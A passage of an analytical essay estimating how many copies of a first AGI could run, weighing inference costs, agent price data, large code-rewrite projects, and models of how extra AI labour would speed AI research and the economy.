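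1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. Two copies of the network play 25,000 games against each other. Each of them searches through possible continuations before every move, calling the network thousands of times. The search makes them much stronger players, and much more expensive ones.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winners of the games.
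4. The new network plays better without any search than the old one did, though not as well as the old one with search. The process starts again from the new network.

Using heavy inference to write training text increases the number of copies a developer could run afterwards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 98 billion FLOP per token and learned from 33 trillion tokens. Writing that much text would take it about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁶ if every token it kept took 100 tokens of thinking. The larger figure is 33 times what the formula gives for training the model. Writing the text and training the model in the same four months would therefore take 34 times as many chips, which could afterwards run about 34 million copies instead of 990,000. At deployment, 100 times more thinking would instead cut the number of copies to 1%. The training example is extreme, since a developer would probably replace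 only part of the text.

Developers do both, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for its successor, o3, and that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the main stage of its training. The reinforcement learning took about 10²⁶ FLOP, and Ord thought it had done little to improve Grok 4.

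Ord doubts that more reinforcement learning can replace much inference scaling. On the o1 charts, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile while it made up only about 1% of training compute, because a developer could increase it tenfold and raise the total by less than a tenth. Once it equals the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that inference scaling was the main form of compute scaling left, which would mean a high r for the first AGI.

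Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the forecast. The 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts without numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it cost so little. Better methods may have improved the exchange rate since then. In one much smaller-scale comparison, a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older one.

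There are also limits to how much of the benefit of long reasoning developers can train into a model that takes little compute to run. Go has a definite winner, so AlphaGo Zero always had a correct result to learn from, but most professional work has no result that clear. As with overtraining, developers can shrink a model only so far, and Epoch AI finds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle.

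### Saving the thinking for hard tasks

Dividing 7.7 million by 100 assumes that the model thinks 100 times longer about everything, which it wouldn't have to do. A developer can use 1,000 times more compute on a deep maths problem and no extra compute on a question the model can answer at once, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every question. As Stewart Hunter and Taylor point out in *Counting AGIs*, a system that knows who starred in the film *Edge of Tomorrow* shouldn't spend hours searching the internet for the answer.

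Suppose 99% of an AGI's work needs only the ordinary amount of thinking and 1% needs 1,000 times as much. The average is then about 11 times the ordinary amount, so the training computers could run 700,000 copies, nine times as many as if every task needed 100 times the ordinary amount. The hard 1% would take up 91% of the computing. A few demanding tasks can therefore determine how many copies a developer can run. Nobody knows how common such tasks would be in a human-level AI's work.

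A developer could also leave the hardest tasks to people at first, because the same chips can do a little very good work or a lot of adequate work, and the second may be worth more. According to one discussion of reasoning models, if extra inference keeps improving the results, then by the time AI as good as the best human experts is abundant, its owner could use the same chips to run a small number of copies that are much better than any expert. On this view, the number of copies the chips can run depends on how capable each copy is.

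### How long would copies stay scarce?

In comments on *Counting AGIs*, several readers discussed a first AGI that needs enormous amounts of inference. One expected this because developers would use every available trick to reach AGI, including swarms of millions of copies that together made up one AGI. This reader also doubted that inference could replace training, since each would run into diminishing returns and developers would have to push both to the limit.

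Another reader agreed that the first AGI would probably be a collection of wildly inefficient hacks, but thought the inefficiency would be too brief to matter in a forecast, because a system that used far more compute than a human brain would have obvious waste to remove and could find much of it by itself within hours or days. A sceptic replied that such a system might amount to one more Einstein, which would perhaps speed up existing laboratories by a factor of 1.2. The sceptic added that the field already has outstanding researchers, and they don't produce leaps every few days. The first reply was that some improvements can be tested so quickly that the gains would come in days.

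Past prices suggest an answer between these two. Epoch AI once estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, and by a factor of 40 a year for GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions. Those are prices per token, so they leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI now considers them poor evidence for this question and estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

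Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Small models that match older large ones, more concise reasoning, better serving software and cheaper chips all contribute to the trend.

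If the price of inference fell 5- to 10-fold a year, a human-level AI that cost $650 an hour would match a $120-an-hour engineer after 9 to 13 months, which is about how long people would have to study it before it became the cheaper option. Price declines at that rate would take two to three years to offset a 100-fold penalty. If the owner's stock of chips also grew 2.6-fold a year, the number of copies would recover in 17 to 22 months, though this estimate is slightly too short because part of the fall in price already comes from better chips. AI that helped with research could shorten all of these periods, but Epoch AI warns that benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of small imitative models, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly.

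Heavy inference also helps pay for the hardware that would run the copies. AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that Epoch AI cites. Whether that investment was sensible depends largely on demand for tokens. When customers pay for agents that think for hours, developers can afford more chips, so W grows. The training share, f, may also fall, because a company that needs most of its fleet to serve users trains on a smaller part of it. These two effects can offset only part of the loss in copies. At the present growth rate, which chip supply already limits, hardware alone would take nearly five years to offset a 100-fold rise in r.

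### What agents cost now

Rising prices for the best models have led many people to suspect that progress depends on spending ever more on each task. Benchmark results offer some support for this. One analysis of price data found that about half of the progress on a set of graduate-level science questions was associated with higher spending on inference.

For agents, the best evidence comes from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would use $1 to $10 of tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, compared with $50 to $100 in wages for the person.

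Ord reached a less reassuring conclusion that December, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*. METR had published a chart showing how each model's time horizon grows with the amount spent per task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. At each model's cheapest point, this ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. The cost rose steeply towards the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than the hourly cost of the engineer it would replace. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord warned that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, perhaps several times too high.

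A later analysis of METR's data found no such trend. On the tasks they completed near their time horizon, the best current models cost about 3% as much as humans, and that share hadn't risen as models improved. When the analyst counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

The two methods use different costs. Ord divided the spending limit a model needs to reach its horizon by the length of that horizon. This limit is high because the horizon depends partly on successes at much longer tasks, which the limit also has to cover. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of over $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length. The analyst found that Ord's method overstated hourly costs by between 9 and 64 times. That seems right, but the median cost of successes is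 also biased, since models may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap.

If 3% is about right, a company could use 30 times as much inference per task without paying more than it would pay a person. Companies competing to automate valuable work first have an obvious reason to do so. The first system to do a particular job well might therefore cost about as much as the person who does it now, even though current agents are cheap.

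Token counts make heavy inference look worse than costs do. One estimate puts an analyst's eight-hour day of work with Claude Opus 4.7 at $7 to $30, or about 7 to 30 million tokens. That is 240 to 1,040 tokens a second, up to 100 times Davidson's standard. Most of those tokens are cached text, which costs far less than new text.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimates that there was enough compute for only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, allowing each 100 output tokens a second. This lower count shows how much the standard matters. One of the post's three methods divides AI companies' revenue by the price of those tokens, which measures what customers were buying rather than what the chips could do. Li and Bye's estimate of 33 million to 171 million agents is a better guide to capacity.

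### A rewrite for $120,000

The cost is now known for a few large projects that are bigger than benchmark tasks but smaller than whole jobs. In 2026 GitHub translated the software that runs its Copilot agent from one programming language (TypeScript) to another (Rust). Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). The project produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months.

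*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's account, the tokens cost about $120,000 and the work took roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that colleagues wrote the parts that connect the code to other software and reviewed the code, though nobody read all 800,000 lines.

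Suppose the work would have taken five engineers 18 months, or about 15,000 hours. The tokens then cost $8 for every hour of human work they replaced. If GitHub's whole bill had gone to renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would have paid for 48,000 chip-hours, or 3.2 for each hour of human work. The real number is probably lower, because token prices also cover the seller's other costs and any profit.

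A similar project gives nearly the same answer without requiring a guess about team size. Agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. According to Willison (2026), they used 690 million tokens of output, 5.9 billion of new input and 72 billion of cached input, at a cost of about $165,000. The output alone is what 73 copies would produce writing 10 tokens a second around the clock. The same money would have been enough to rent about 250 H100s for those 11 days, or 3.4 for each copy.

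If an AGI used chips at the rate these agents did, the two million H100s that could do a 10²⁸ FLOP training run could run about 600,000 copies, a thirteenth of the original estimate. That is a much smaller reduction than Ord's 100-fold, but rewriting a program is close to the ideal job for an agent, because the old program serves as an exact specification and tests can show whether the new one behaves the same way. Engineer's Codex notes that agents still miss behaviour nobody wrote down, and that building something new is harder because there is often no way to check the result. An AGI would also have to build new things, which would probably take more inference.

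## Whether more copies mean a sudden effect

The first copies of AGI would probably work on AI research, whether there were 600,000 of them or several million. Davidson expects shorter delays in adopting AI there than in most of the economy, because a developer using AI in its own laboratory has no customers to win over and fewer regulations to satisfy.

### A much larger research staff

Davidson forecasts superintelligence within a year of AGI because he estimates that more than ten times the research labour would let algorithmic efficiency double in a month or less, instead of a year.

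That is 12 times the old pace, and ten times as many researchers wouldn't normally produce it. Researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. Two teams test the same idea, or one team has to wait for another's result. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and often describe it with an exponent, λ:

Speed of research ∝ (research labour)^λ

If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If it is 0.7, ten times the labour gives about five times the speed (10^0.7), so efficiency would double in 2.4 months. Doubling it in one month would take 35 times the labour. Davidson ranked this penalty as the third most important input to takeoff speed, after the training requirement and the gap between partial and full automation.

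The table applies the penalty to the first-day populations from the last section, which range from 7.7 million copies down to 77,000 if each task takes 100 times more inference. It assumes that 20,000 people do the research today, that each copy is as good as one of them, and that all the copies do research.

| Copies doing research | Labour compared with today | Speed if λ is 0.7 | Speed if λ is 0.4 |
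|---|---|---|---|
| 77,000 | 4.9 times | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| 770,000 | 40 times | 13 times | 4.4 times |
| 7.7 million | 386 times | 65 times | 11 times |

Davidson's one-month doubling time for efficiency is plausible in the middle row with the milder penalty, and nearly plausible in the bottom row with the harsher penalty. In the top row, efficiency would take at least four months to double.

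Davidson also expected the copies to work without sleep, to be better than people at some of the work, and perhaps to think much faster. Speed helps with the penalty because a copy that works ten times as fast can do ten steps in a row while a person does one. Sandberg thought 1,000 people working for ten years would have the same advantage over 10,000 people working for one.

The jump might also be smaller than a comparison with today's research suggests, because weaker AI would have sped up the work before the first AGIs arrived. In Davidson's simulations, the median time for algorithmic efficiency to double was 2.4 years when full automation was five years away, 1.2 years when it was two years away, and about ten weeks when it was one year away.

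### The same chips run the experiments

Testing a new idea for training AI usually requires training a model, so the copies would compete for chips with their own experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats running the AIs, testing their ideas and training their successors as separate uses of compute. In its analysis, any of these could hold up progress, as could a shortage of human labour or data.

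The experiments could easily cost more than the researchers. In one online discussion, a commenter imagined giving each researcher 2,000 GPUs around the clock, which would cost $35 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour. Running a copy on one GPU would cost about $17,500 a year. At that ratio, a cluster of two million GPUs would support only about 1,000 researchers. The commenter guessed that a developer would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AIs. If so, at most a sixth of the chips would run copies, and the 7.7 million copies would fall to 1.3 million or fewer.

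The best number of copies depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can compensate for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. At zero, they work only in a fixed ratio, like cars and drivers.

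Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case of mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. The formula is:

Speed of research = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.2

Both inputs start at 1, and the equal weights reproduce Forethought's result that unlimited AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Progress speeds up slowly towards that limit. With experiment compute held fixed, ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the speed, and 1,000 times the labour gives about ten times. Reaching Davidson's 12-fold speed-up would take about 2,000 times today's labour, more than five times what 7.7 million copies would supply.

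Epoch AI has used this kind of reasoning to argue that a software-driven acceleration could last only until compute ran short. It conceded that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other in AI research, and relied on evidence from other parts of the economy.

### Does progress feed itself?

Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which can then do more research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether this loop would speed up or die away if the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

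Its toy model starts with one AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the AGI needs half as much compute, so the chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

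Outside the toy model, Forethought expresses this as the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/returns − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if returns are above 1. Starting from a doubling time of 30 days:

- With returns of 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.
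- With returns of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and keep shortening until something else gets in the way.

Estimates of past returns vary a lot. The best estimate is 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to include improvements that these measurements miss, such as new abilities. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was growing throughout this past progress but wouldn't grow in this scenario. The final range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

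The number of copies on the first day doesn't decide which of these happens, but it affects how long the first doubling takes, and the later doublings scale in proportion. With returns of 3, all the doublings together take about 2.7 times as long as the first. If the first takes a month, the explosion lasts less than three months. If it takes four months, as with 77,000 copies and the milder penalty, the explosion lasts nearly 11 months. Forethought also allows for a much smaller start. If a copy needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until the running cost fell.

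Forethought gives reasons why fixed hardware might not stop the loop. Experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, and small ones can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Training runs could also get shorter. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute.

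The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research and gets opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. In the second, which accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the leading models, the elasticity is about zero, so more copies would add almost nothing without more chips for experiments.

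The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Past trends alone don't settle this. By one estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. This suggests that people are now the scarcer input, which would make a large effect from copies more likely. But the leading models have also become much larger, so the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory can run has grown far less than its stock of chips.

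Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on compute and wages are limited, and they plan randomised trials. The post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for experiments, because experts disagree widely. For now, a sharp acceleration in AI research is a serious possibility, but the number of AI copies we could run is weak evidence for it.

### A hundred million workers

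The United States has about 135 million full-time workers. If a developer could start 100 million copies, as Aschenbrenner suggested, and each worked around the clock at human speed, they would work as many hours as 420 million full-time employees, about three times the number in the United States. This workforce could exist within days of the end of a training run.

Output wouldn't rise in proportion to the number of AI copies, because much of the economy depends on buildings, machines and physical work. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs would raise world output about sixfold if the stock of machines and equipment stayed the same.

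Until AI can do every task, the tasks it can't do limit output more tightly. As in a research project, output doubles if AI takes over half of all tasks and only keeps pace with people. With Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, an unlimited number of copies would raise output at most eightfold. If AI could do three-quarters of tasks, output would rise fourfold if AI only kept pace with people, and at most 64-fold with unlimited copies.

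So a surplus of copies makes each new ability more valuable. Suppose an owner already has many more copies than it can usefully employ on half of all tasks. When a better model can do three-quarters of them, the limit on output rises eightfold at once, and the owner already has the copies needed to approach it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI research. Greater efficiency gives a developer more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper's model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so its results don't cover whether those would slow progress.

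These are limits on what the economy could produce if firms used AI wherever it was profitable, and firms take time to do that. Before AI can handle an insurer's claims, the insurer has to connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and reorganise its remaining staff. Because of such delays, Davidson thought it plausible that AI able to overpower humanity could exist before AI was adding $10 trillion a year to world output. A large first-day population could therefore transform a few laboratories long before it had a noticeable effect on economic statistics.

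### What coding agents have changed so far

Programming gives the best early evidence of how abundant AI labour turns into finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. For each of three kinds of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone), they compared developers who adopted it with similar developers from the same week a year earlier.

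Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent took the increase to 140%, and adding the second took it to 180%. The increase was much larger for lines of code and much smaller for finished software:

| Stage of the work | Output with all three tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
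| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People who adopt a new tool may be in a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription showed no lasting gain, and those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made about 23% more commits in the long run. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that increase.

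The estimate of a 30% rise in releases may be too low, since it leaves out the effect of agents that work alone. Demirer and colleagues couldn't separate those agents' effect on releases from the developers' own work.

They explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as checking code or deciding what to release. Their model fits the autocomplete data best with an elasticity of 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%, and releases, five stages later, by about 9%. Autocomplete alone had raised releases by 10%. Agents did better because they also helped with later stages, such as preparing changes for review.

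Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, and very sharply in Apple's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may have been worse, or people may need more time to discover them.

These results apply best to AI that still needs people for some of the work. A hundred million copies of a system that writes excellent code but can't judge what to build would mostly add to the work waiting for people who can. AGI, by definition, could do the judging and checking as well. If copies took over every stage, the human bottleneck in the model would disappear, and the 0.25 figure would no longer limit output. Demirer and colleagues already see AI moving into later stages, and they expect this to narrow the gap between code and releases.

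Other limits would remain. Copies can't make customers adopt more software than they want, and AI research often ends with an experiment that needs chips. The elasticity of 0.25 doesn't measure the limit from chips, because it describes AI and human effort rather than labour and compute. Developers might also keep people involved to check that the copies' work is safe. If every change needed a person's approval, the number of reviewers would limit how quickly 100 million copies could change anything.
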